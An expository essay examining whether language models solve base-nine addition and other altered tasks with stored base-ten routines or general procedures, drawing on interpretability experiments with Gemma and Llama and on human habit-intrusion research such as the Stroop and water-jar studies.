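Another way to test for recall is to disguise the puzzle. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their trivial puzzles in a new setting but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. If a model fails because it recognises the famous text, the disguise should help. All nine models in this comparison did better on the disguised versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. o1 rose from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

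Malek and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation, but both of their rules for choosing puzzles would make the disguised ones look easier even if recall played no part. They looked for trivial puzzles that models got wrong, and they kept a disguised version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Surprisingly, the gap wasn't larger. o1 still failed on 41% of the disguised puzzles, so recognising the famous wording can't be the whole explanation.

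*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models were nearly perfect on most classic probability paradoxes, but that their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers changed the story without altering the logic. A model using a general method for such problems should have lost less accuracy. The researchers also altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors, so that switching was wrong. Several models still recommended switching.

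Even when a model gives an answer that the altered problem can't support, it may not be recalling the original answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Some answers from three frontier models contradicted the altered examples. The models could have memorised the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from more common languages, and the study doesn't rule out either explanation.

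The boat problem is closer to base-nine addition than any of the riddles are. o1 added two speeds, multiplied by a time and divided by a third speed, which solves any problem in which a boat sails downstream and back. The method failed here because the boat was drifting, much as base-ten addition fails when the base is nine. A single transcript can't rule out that o1 had seen the original problem with the same numbers. Repeating the test with unusual speeds, such as 17.3 and 2.9 km/h, would help to settle this. If o1 again added the two speeds, that would suggest it was following a stored routine, since it would have no memorised answer to recall.

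## What happens inside the model

A model's answers and written steps can suggest that it adds in base ten and then corrects the result, but they cannot confirm it. Researchers test this by changing parts of the network while it runs. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of the evidence comes from small open models released in 2024 or earlier, which answered without written reasoning.

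### Layers, heads and patches

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the model's prediction for the next token. Gemma 2, the model that Ye and colleagues used for base eight, has 42 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Gemma has 16 heads per layer, or 672 in all. A neuron responds to patterns in a single token's list by adding to that list.

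Ablation means removing the output of one part, or replacing it with something uninformative, to see what the model can no longer do. In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, save the output of one part during the first run, and insert it at the same place in the second. In path patching, they insert the saved output along only one route, such as from one head to another, to find out which parts feed into which.

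### Adding one to every sum

Ye and colleagues started with a simpler changed task than base-eight addition. Their prompts contained examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by an unfinished sum such as 3 + 3, where the answer that fits the examples is 7 instead of the usual 6. All six models they tested could follow the pattern to some extent, and the best were almost perfect with eight examples.

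To find the parts of Gemma responsible, the researchers also ran it on ordinary examples (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4). They inserted the output of one head at a time from the ordinary run into the changed run, and looked for heads that moved the answer from 7 back towards 6. Eighteen of the 672 heads stood out. Ye and colleagues propose that they work like this:

1. At the equals sign in "1 + 1 =", the network has already drafted the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3. Eight heads copy information from the equals sign to the 3, so that the draft and the actual answer can be compared there.
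2. At the final equals sign, six heads in later layers copy the result from the examples and add one to the new draft.
3. Four heads in the last two layers help to settle the output. Their role is the least clear, since their combined effect favours the ordinary answer.

The prediction that the researchers read from intermediate layers began to differ noticeably between the two runs only after layer 25, which supports the idea of a draft.

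With sixteen examples, Gemma answered 86% of the changed sums correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six heads in the second step with those from the ordinary run, its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads had little effect. Setting the outputs of the original six to zero had the same result as replacing them, so the inserted outputs were not needed to push the model towards ordinary addition.

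The researchers also tested whether these heads could add one without any addition in the prompt. They took a prompt such as "2 = 2, 3 =", where the obvious answer is 3, and added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones. This made 4 more likely. No single head produced the whole effect. One favoured the next number up, another suppressed the number below, and a third favoured all larger numbers.

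The same heads also matter in tasks other than addition. In one test, the examples answered multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one. In another, a cipher, they shifted each letter two places along the alphabet. Ablating the six heads reduced accuracy to 12% on the quiz and 36% on the cipher, and ablating all nine reduced it to almost zero on both. The heads' effects also changed with the size of the shift, and one head specialised in shifts of two. So this part of Gemma does take something like a parameter from the prompt, but it is the size of a shift, not a number base.

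Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is incomplete. They measured how strongly Gemma favoured 6 over 7, with a negative score meaning it favoured 7. The score was 7.17 after ordinary examples and −1.26 after changed ones. When only the eighteen heads were left to work normally, the score after changed examples was 0.56. That recovers 78.4% of the difference, but Gemma still slightly favoured 6, the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the share recovered to 89%.

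They also left the role of the neurons to future work, although their tests suggest that neurons are important at some positions. All their tasks had two steps, and the second was always some kind of shift. They don't claim that the mechanism could apply any other function.

### Base-eight sums in three cases

A mechanism for adding a fixed amount may seem unlikely to help with base-eight addition. It can help because the base-eight answer is often the base-ten answer plus 2. Ye and colleagues used sums with two-digit answers, which fall into three cases:

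| Right-hand column adds up to | Example | Base-ten answer | Base-eight answer | Digits to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Right-hand only |

When you add 13 + 35, you carry in base eight but not in base ten, so both digits of the answer differ between the bases. Only the right-hand digit differs for 25 + 16, because you carry in both.

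The algorithm that Ye and colleagues propose as a possible description of the model's method starts from the base-ten sum:

```
add_in_base_eight(a, b):
    c = base-ten sum of a and b
    s = right-hand digit of a + right-hand digit of b
    if s is 8 or 9:
        right-hand digit of c = (right-hand digit of c + 2) mod 10
        left-hand digit of c = left-hand digit of c + 1
    else if s is 10 or more:
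        right-hand digit of c = right-hand digit of c + 2
    return c
```

Both adjustments add 2 to the base-ten sum (48 + 2 = 50 and 41 + 2 = 43). The difficulty is the condition, because the model must add 2 when the right-hand column reaches eight and leave the sum unchanged otherwise.

Gemma was bad at applying this condition. The researchers ran the test already described for sums like 13 + 35 on 100 sums of each kind, and recorded which digits of its answer differed from the base-ten answer:

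| Right-hand column adds up to | Neither digit changed | Only right-hand | Only left-hand | Both | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 83 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The published counts in the last row add up to 97. The correction was missing or incomplete in 84 of 100 sums when both digits needed changing, and missing in 83 when only the right-hand digit did. Gemma also changed seven answers that were already right.

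With the six heads ablated, all 300 answers were base-ten sums, so any corrections Gemma made evidently depended on those heads. This is the most direct evidence that a model reaches a changed answer by way of the familiar one. It is slightly weaker than the evidence for adding one, because the replacement outputs came from a prompt with base-ten examples, and the check that set the heads' outputs to zero covered only that simpler task.

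Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. If a test drew evenly from all sums of two two-digit numbers with two-digit answers, 64% of the sums would need no correction. A program that could add only in base ten would therefore score 64%. Based on the counts in the table, Gemma would score about 65%, because its good corrections would barely outnumber its harmful ones. Ye and colleagues report that ablation substantially reduced accuracy on their main base-eight test, which may therefore have contained a different mix of sums.

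The prompts in this experiment never mentioned base eight. Gemma had to infer the rule from 32 solved sums, and in a random selection only about eleven of them would differ from ordinary addition. A person might take those eleven for misprints. Gemma may therefore have missed the corrections because it failed to work out the rule, and the results don't show what it would do if the prompt stated the base.

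The proposed mechanism also needs examples, because it gets its correction from the difference between the network's draft and the answer printed in an example. It therefore can't explain how GPT-4 got 82% of its base-eight sums right from an instruction alone.

### Months as numbers

A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model uses base-ten addition to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, rather than counting forward or moving around an internal circle of twelve months.

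They showed this by patching between month questions and ordinary sums. They located a small part of the model's internal activity at the final token that carried the result, then copied that part from a run on "6 + 8 =" into a run on an unrelated month question. The model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps around to. It converted inserted sums into the right month about as often as it normally answered month questions correctly.

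When the researchers patched in the other direction, inserting the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 8 and 6, or sometimes 114. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model gave different numbers for them after patching. Patching never made the model more likely to name a month, which suggests that the sum is converted to a month later in the network.

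Llama's mistakes came mostly from converting the sum to a month. It got every question right when the sum was 12 or less and so already matched a month. Accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Yet when Llama gave a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", patching still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of attempts. Gemma was likewise reliable at the familiar calculation in base eight but not at the correction. But because 30 isn't a month, Llama's failed conversions appeared as wrong months, and nobody could have recognised the base-ten step from the answers.

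Feucht and colleagues also found that the network represents a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and some larger round numbers, and that it can add each remainder separately. Goodfire, a company that took part in the study, works through 6 + 8 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The remainders of the sum are 0 after division by 2, 4 after division by 5, and 4 after division by 10. These fit 14, 24, 34 and so on, and remainders for larger divisors such as 100 narrow the choice to 14. The divisors suit base ten. The researchers didn't find 12 among them when the network calculated with months, or 7 when it calculated with days of the week.

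Much of the computation depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting their output to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and those that matter for days of the week are both subsets of these 28.

Llama succeeds with months but may not have a general method for sums that wrap around at a given number. Feucht and colleagues also asked it directly for remainders, as in "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", which requires the same calculation as the month question. It did poorly for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24, even when the sums were no larger than in the calendar tasks. The model may therefore have learned the step from 14 to February specifically for months. The study doesn't establish how that step works.

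The evidence is also less clear for days of the week. Patched sums matched the right days only if Monday counted as 5, which the researchers can't explain well. They also had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers by adjusting the remainders directly. For this reason, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

### Numbers in base-ten digits

The remainders suggest that the dependence on base ten begins with how models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024) tested this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* with probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to read off some property. They fitted probes to 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every base-ten digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral 7B. For most other bases, they recovered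 every digit at most about 20% of the time. A probe fitted to recover the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Llama 3 receives any number up to 999 as a single token, so its internal division of numbers into digits doesn't just copy how its input was split. Its mistakes reflected the same division. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had gotten only one digit wrong.

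Levy and Geva also altered the signals for individual digits inside the network. For a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they changed the signal for the tens digit so that it should encode 2 instead of 7. The model gave exactly the intended answer, here 325, in only 10% of such attempts, though about half of its answers were close. Changing the hundreds or units digit succeeded 15% of the time. These rates are well above the 0.1% expected by chance, but low enough that the model may also represent the same number in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

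These results don't quite show that base-nine addition is difficult for such a model. The base-nine probe tested whether the network represents the decimal number 27 as a 3 and a 0, its digits in base nine. But the numeral 27 consists of a 2 and a 7 in any base, and those are the digits a solver needs to add column by column in base nine. The low scores are evidence that the model doesn't routinely convert numbers into other bases, but it could still add in base nine by keeping the written digits and carrying at nine.

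How a network combines the digits may matter more, and training affects this. In *Convergent Evolution*, networks that learned to add in base ten or base fifteen developed remainders that suited their base, but a network trained in base sixteen showed no readable remainders. The paper attributes this difference to the factors of each base. Ten is 2 × 5 and fifteen is 3 × 5, so a network can split the problem into two smaller, independent ones, but sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and can't be split this way. By that reasoning, eight (2 × 2 × 2) and nine (3 × 3) can't be split either. A network trained to add in base nine might therefore develop quite a different method from one trained in base ten, though the study did not train a base-nine network.

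Larger models may depend less on base ten. The same study probed ordinary language models for the remainder of a number after division by nine, with scores from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, scored 10.5, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 92.0. Both were nearly perfect for division by ten. A solver needs the remainder after division by nine to write each digit of a base-nine sum. The probe shows that DeepSeek-V3 contains this information, but not that the model uses it to add.

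### Many small rules or one adder

These models may not have an addition routine at all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that they rely on a "bag of heuristics". They studied four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron responded strongly to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons responded to other patterns. Each slightly raised the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they made it the highest.

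Nikankin and colleagues found that the models needed only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers for most of their arithmetic. For each operation, the researchers compared the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama 3 with a list of simple rules, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. A neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a rule on more than 60% of the problems compared, so many neurons may follow their rule only loosely. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

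Other researchers describe a more orderly process. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models place numbers on a spiral and add them much as one adds hours on a clock. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that neurons mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention heads mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining memorised results for small sums with estimates of size, using internal features that it can reuse in other contexts.

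These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 is a crude rule on its own, but it could also be part of an adder that computes the last digit separately. Nikankin et al. and Feucht et al. studied closely related versions of Llama 3, and both found that a small number of neurons with simple response patterns do most of the computation. They disagree mainly about whether the combination counts as an algorithm. The same neurons handle sums, months and hours, which is a good reason to think that they form at least a shared mechanism rather than a separate collection of tricks for each kind of question.

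More important for base-nine addition, none of these accounts includes an input for the base. A remembered result for 7 + 2 gives 9, although the answer in base nine is written 10, and a clock face with ten hours starts again at ten. A bag of heuristics that worked only in base ten would also count as a stored routine, but unlike the short program for base-ten addition, it has no single line where someone could replace 10 with 9.

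This makes it less plausible that these small models use a general arithmetic procedure with the base left at ten, but it doesn't rule it out. Most of the experiments used only ordinary base-ten sums, so they would have missed any part of a network that becomes active only when the prompt names another base.

### A base-ten sum with a correction

The remaining difficulty is how to classify a model that always adds in base ten and then corrects the result. In principle, such a method can be completely general. For any base below ten, the correct answer is the base-ten sum plus a correction:

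correct answer = base-ten sum + (10 − base) × carries

Here "carries" is a number written with a 1 for each column that carries in the new base and a 0 for each that doesn't. In base nine, both columns of 27 + 62 carry, so the answer is 89 + 1 × 11 = 100. In base eight, only the right-hand column of 13 + 35 carries, so the answer is 48 + 2 × 1 = 50. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may do base-eight sums by adding 22 to the base-ten answer. This is correct when both columns carry, as in 56 + 47, where the base-ten sum is 103 and the base-eight sum is 125.

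A model that applied this formula in every base would have a parameterised procedure, even though one component could add only in base ten. Some computer processors similarly add decimal numbers by adding the digits in binary and then adding 6 wherever a decimal digit has overflowed, and they can clearly add in decimal. The correction is a substantial part of the calculation, though, because determining which columns carry in base nine takes much of the work of adding in base nine.

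Gemma's base-ten addition fits the definition of a stored routine. Gemma also has a correction, though the two together are not a parameterised procedure for addition. The correction is general in one respect, since the same heads shift sums, letters and quiz answers by different amounts. But it takes only an amount to add, and base-eight addition also needs a rule for when to add it. The routine and the correction together can produce some correct base-eight answers that the routine alone could not, but they fail on most sums that need a correction.

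If other models work like this, an intrusion error reveals less about how wrong answers differ from right ones. Given 27 + 62 in base nine, a model that answers 89 and one that answers 100 could both have computed 89 first, with only the second correcting it. Although the error would be good evidence that a model ran a base-ten routine, a correct answer would not be evidence that it hadn't.

The patching method used for calendar months could test this directly. An investigator could tell a model to work in base nine, choose sums that it gets right, and copy its internal result from successive layers into an ordinary addition prompt. If the prompt produced 89 with the result from an earlier layer and 100 with the result from a later one, the model would have corrected a base-ten sum. If it produced 100 from the start, the model would probably have carried at nine or used some other method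 that doesn't pass through the familiar answer.

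## The same errors in people who know the rule

An intrusion error would show that a solver lacks a general procedure only if solvers with such a procedure never made these errors. We can test this in people by asking them to state a rule and then seeing whether habit interferes when they apply it. Psychologists have studied this for nearly a century, though mostly with tasks other than arithmetic in unusual bases.

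### Naming colours and measuring water

In 1935 the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 printed items as fast as they could. When the items were solid squares, the students took 63 seconds on average. When the items were colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, they took 110 seconds. They all understood the instruction to name the ink and ignore the word, but the habit of reading interfered.

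Stroop told the students to correct any mistakes as they went, so the habit mainly slowed them down, by about half a second per word. A language model that answers without written reasoning can't slow down like this, because it passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Interference that only delays a person could therefore make a model answer wrongly. The fairest comparisons would pair hurried people with models that answer at once, and unhurried people with models that reason in writing.

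Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, created a new habit within minutes. The task is to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known size. These three problems come from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*:

| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Amount wanted | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
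| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | A − C |

People who had practised on five problems like the top one usually applied the long method to problems like the middle one. Almost everyone in a control group without the practice used the short method. But the long method also gives the right amount in the middle problem, so using it there isn't an intrusion error, and only the bottom problem is a discriminating item.

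Without special pressure, 58% of the children in one comparison failed a problem of the bottom kind. When experimenters told a class that the test was timed and that the principal would see the results, 95 of 98 children failed. These figures may include children who found no answer, so they aren't intrusion rates. But the children could presumably subtract 3 from 28, so a lack of arithmetic probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

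A warning could also weaken the habit. After Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half used the short method on the remaining problems. The warning didn't teach them the short method, so they must already have been able to find it.

More practice makes the habit stronger. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that they became steadily less flexible as the number rose. The habit can also persist when people are trying to avoid it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recordings of people thinking aloud as they looked for a different solution but kept starting with the wrong jar. Most adults have practised base-ten addition for years, so we should expect them to slip into it at least occasionally when adding in base nine.

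### When a habit replaces an intention

The psychologist Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), used the term "capture error" for an everyday mistake in which a familiar sequence of actions takes over from an intended one that begins the same way. In an example from William James, a person goes to the bedroom to change for dinner, starts undressing and ends up in bed.

James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), described similar "strong habit intrusions". They tend to happen when people intend to depart from a routine but are thinking about something else at the moment they need to do so.

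When adding 27 + 62 in base nine, the base-nine and base-ten methods diverge only after the solver has added 7 and 2 in the right-hand column. A person concentrating on the digits could easily write 9 and continue in base ten, even after explaining the rule correctly a minute earlier.

Capture errors are the human counterpart of a procedure whose base has stayed at ten. They show that at least one kind of solver does fail in this way, so the same explanation for models' errors is more than a logical possibility raised to weaken the inference to a stored routine.

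### Telling a wrong rule from a lapse

A person may also write 89 because they have the wrong rule. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed how to infer such a rule from children's subtraction. They wrote faulty procedures as computer programs and looked for one that reproduced all of a child's answers on a test, including the wrong ones.

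A single answer is rarely enough to identify the error. For 253 − 118, which is 135, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger writes 145. So does a child who borrows but forgets to reduce the next digit. The problem 252 − 118, which is 134, distinguishes the two errors, because the faulty rule gives 146 and the forgotten step gives 144.

The same reasoning applies to base nine. A person who gives the base-ten answer to every sum where the two bases differ probably doesn't have the rule, or isn't trying to use it. Someone who does so on one sum in ten, and corrects it when asked to check, has evidently slipped. Counting errors over many sums is therefore more informative than examining one, although a person who knew the rule but kept forgetting the base would also make the error every time.

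### Adults calculating in other bases

Trainee teachers often study arithmetic in base five or eight because it makes them work out place value and carrying again. They would be an ideal group for counting intrusion errors, but classroom studies have mostly followed how their explanations develop, without sorting their wrong answers by whether those answers would be right in base ten. Textbooks warn students against carrying at ten, which suggests that teachers see the error regularly, but the warnings don't show how often it happens.

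Trainees can also make the opposite mistake and think the base matters when it doesn't. Helen Khoury and Rina Zazkis, in *On Fractions and Non-Standard Representations* (1994), asked trainee teachers whether one half written in base three was equal to one half written in base five. It is, because the digits 1 and 2 mean the same in both bases, so someone who ignored the bases would have answered correctly. Most of the trainees believed that a fraction's value changed with the base.

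Trainees are also imperfect examples of people who know the rule, because many are still learning it. The evidence that knowledge and habit can conflict is much stronger for the Stroop task and the water-jar problems than for number bases.

### An alphabet in a new order

People and models have also taken the same tests of letter-string analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) with problems that used a shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-3 generally did much worse than people.

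The reordered alphabet ends in p d i c s e. In one problem, b f z t becomes b f z n, where n is the letter after t in the new order. The letters p d i c should then become p d i s. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d, which is an intrusion error.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested people and three OpenAI models more systematically. They used the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and lists of symbols. The 134 people whose answers they kept averaged 75% correct, with little difference between alphabets. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. To check comprehension, they also asked GPT-4 for the next or previous letter, and it answered correctly at least 93% of the time in every alphabet.

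Models could solve many of the test problems while ignoring the new alphabetical order. Removing a repeated letter doesn't require an alphabet, and in a published prompt that swaps only b and u, the letter after l is still m. The models' loss of accuracy therefore probably understates the difficulty they had with the new order.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted 184 wrong answers from people and about 160 each from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Some of the models' errors came from using the ordinary alphabet, a mistake very few people made. The category that contains these errors made up 31% of GPT-3's sample and 33% of GPT-4's, but it also includes other mistakes, such as adding two letters instead of one. Using the ordinary alphabet therefore explains at most about a third of the wrong answers in each model's sample.

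Following a different but defensible rule accounted for 39% of people's errors, compared with 22% of GPT-4's. For example, someone told that a b c d becomes a b c e might infer the rule "replace the last letter with e" and change i j k l to i j k e.

### Could the models simply not count?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered another explanation for the models' failures. They argued that a solver has to count to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models of the time counted badly. When they asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

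When GPT-4 could write and run computer code, it did about as well as people on the shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the problems, and the version with code solved 22.5% when told not to use it, so the improvement depended on running code. Written reasoning alone helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below people.

An earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), describes ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It got nine wrong because it used a step of one and didn't run code to check. It did check the other one, and got it right. GPT-4 had a method that worked but often didn't use it, much like a person who makes a capture error.

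Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation because one can see that s comes after c in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. This is a good objection for steps of one place, especially since GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter. It is weaker for steps of two places, which require some counting and on which people also did worse.

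Code also changes the task, because it turns the letters b f z t into the numbers 6 7 8 9. Webb and colleagues accept that this makes the problem more familiar, but reply that people often solve new problems the same way. The closest equivalent in arithmetic is converting to decimal, adding, and converting back, a general method that still relies on base-ten addition. GPT-4's success with code is evidence that it could work out the intended rule, but not that it could apply the rule directly in the new alphabet.

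The original comparison was also unequal in time. The human participants had up to ten minutes for six problems, while the prompt for GPT-4 without code told it to give only the answer. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, likewise limited models to ten tokens per answer. They compared four models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine:

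| Accuracy (%) | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children scored lower than three of the four models on alphabet problems but higher than all four on symbols. Claude was still good at naming neighbouring symbols, so not knowing the order doesn't explain its loss of accuracy. The symbols had no familiar order, though, so these failures weren't caused by an old order overriding a new one.

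More recent models do far better on the shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' test to five models in November 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with one-place steps and 97% of those with two-place steps. Kimi-K3 solved 91% and 85%, and GLM-5.3 only 59% and 30%. People had scored 51.5% on the two-place problems in Webb and colleagues' experiment.

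The test uses a single shuffled alphabet that has been public since 2023, so these models could have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, GPT-5.4's result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't handle a reordered alphabet. People got nearly half of the two-place problems wrong, yet hardly anyone would conclude that they don't understand what it means for one letter to follow another.

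### Competence, performance and time

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Distraction and limited memory can make people produce sentences they would recognise as ungrammatical. Likewise, a person who knows how base nine works but writes 89 in a hurry has performed poorly but does not necessarily lack competence.

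Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to changed tasks. They conjecture that people may do worse under changed rules when time is short, but not necessarily when they have plenty of time to reason and revise. They didn't test people. They acknowledge that their models may not have had enough opportunity to work out their answers. Solved examples might count as extra opportunity, but GPT-4 still did worse on the changed tasks when given them.

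Research on the water jars partly supports the conjecture. In *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, Matter gave 104 students a version in which they measured out flu vaccine, with either one minute or two and a half minutes per problem. The measured effect of habit was 54% with one minute, and between 28% and 42% with more time and no limit on the vaccine.

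Extra time therefore reduced the habit but didn't eliminate it. A reason to look for a better method helped more. The effect was 32% among students who had the longer time and were told that they had just enough vaccine if they used the most economical solutions. It fell to 17% when students also saw scale drawings of the containers. Wu and colleagues' conjecture may be right about what people can do, but ample time alone doesn't ensure that they do it.

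The letter-string results are also mixed. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did about equally well in familiar and unfamiliar alphabets on simple problems, as the conjecture predicts. On harder problems, which added a complication such as doubled letters, their accuracy averaged 36% across all alphabets. They did poorly even in the ordinary alphabet, and worse with symbols. Nobody compared timed and untimed groups on these problems, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have improved with more time.

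The missing experiment would give people and models the same discriminating sums in base nine, along with base-ten sums of similar length and the same number of carries. Everyone would first have to pass the comprehension check. Some people would have a few seconds per sum, and others would have pencil, paper and unlimited time. The models would answer the sums both with and without written reasoning. If people's intrusion errors were only failures of performance, they should become rare in the untimed group. If they remained common, Wu and colleagues' conjecture would be doubtful even for people.

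### What the human errors imply about models

The human evidence shows that people can have a general procedure and still give the familiar answer. An error in base nine on its own therefore can't rule out that a model has a general procedure, and neither can a high error rate on a hard test.

People's errors come from well-practised routines. An adult who answers a base-nine sum with 89 has probably added in base ten out of habit, even if they can also add in base nine. So despite the comparison with people, we can still infer that a base-ten routine produced the answer. The comparison only undermines the further claim that the solver has no other method.

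The comparison also does not show that a model's errors are lapses. We credit people with knowing the general procedure because they can solve new sums when they have time, notice their mistakes and explain the correction. We need similar evidence to conclude the same about a model, such as correct answers in rare bases or a reliable improvement when the prompt repeats the base. A model's statement of the rule is weaker evidence than a person's, because explanations of number bases are common in training text and a model could reproduce one without being able to apply it.

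The causes may also differ. A person can get distracted or run out of time, whereas a model that answers 89 has the words "base nine" in its prompt throughout. Its error could still come from failing to use that information, but we can't tell whether it does from the experiments with water jars and coloured words.
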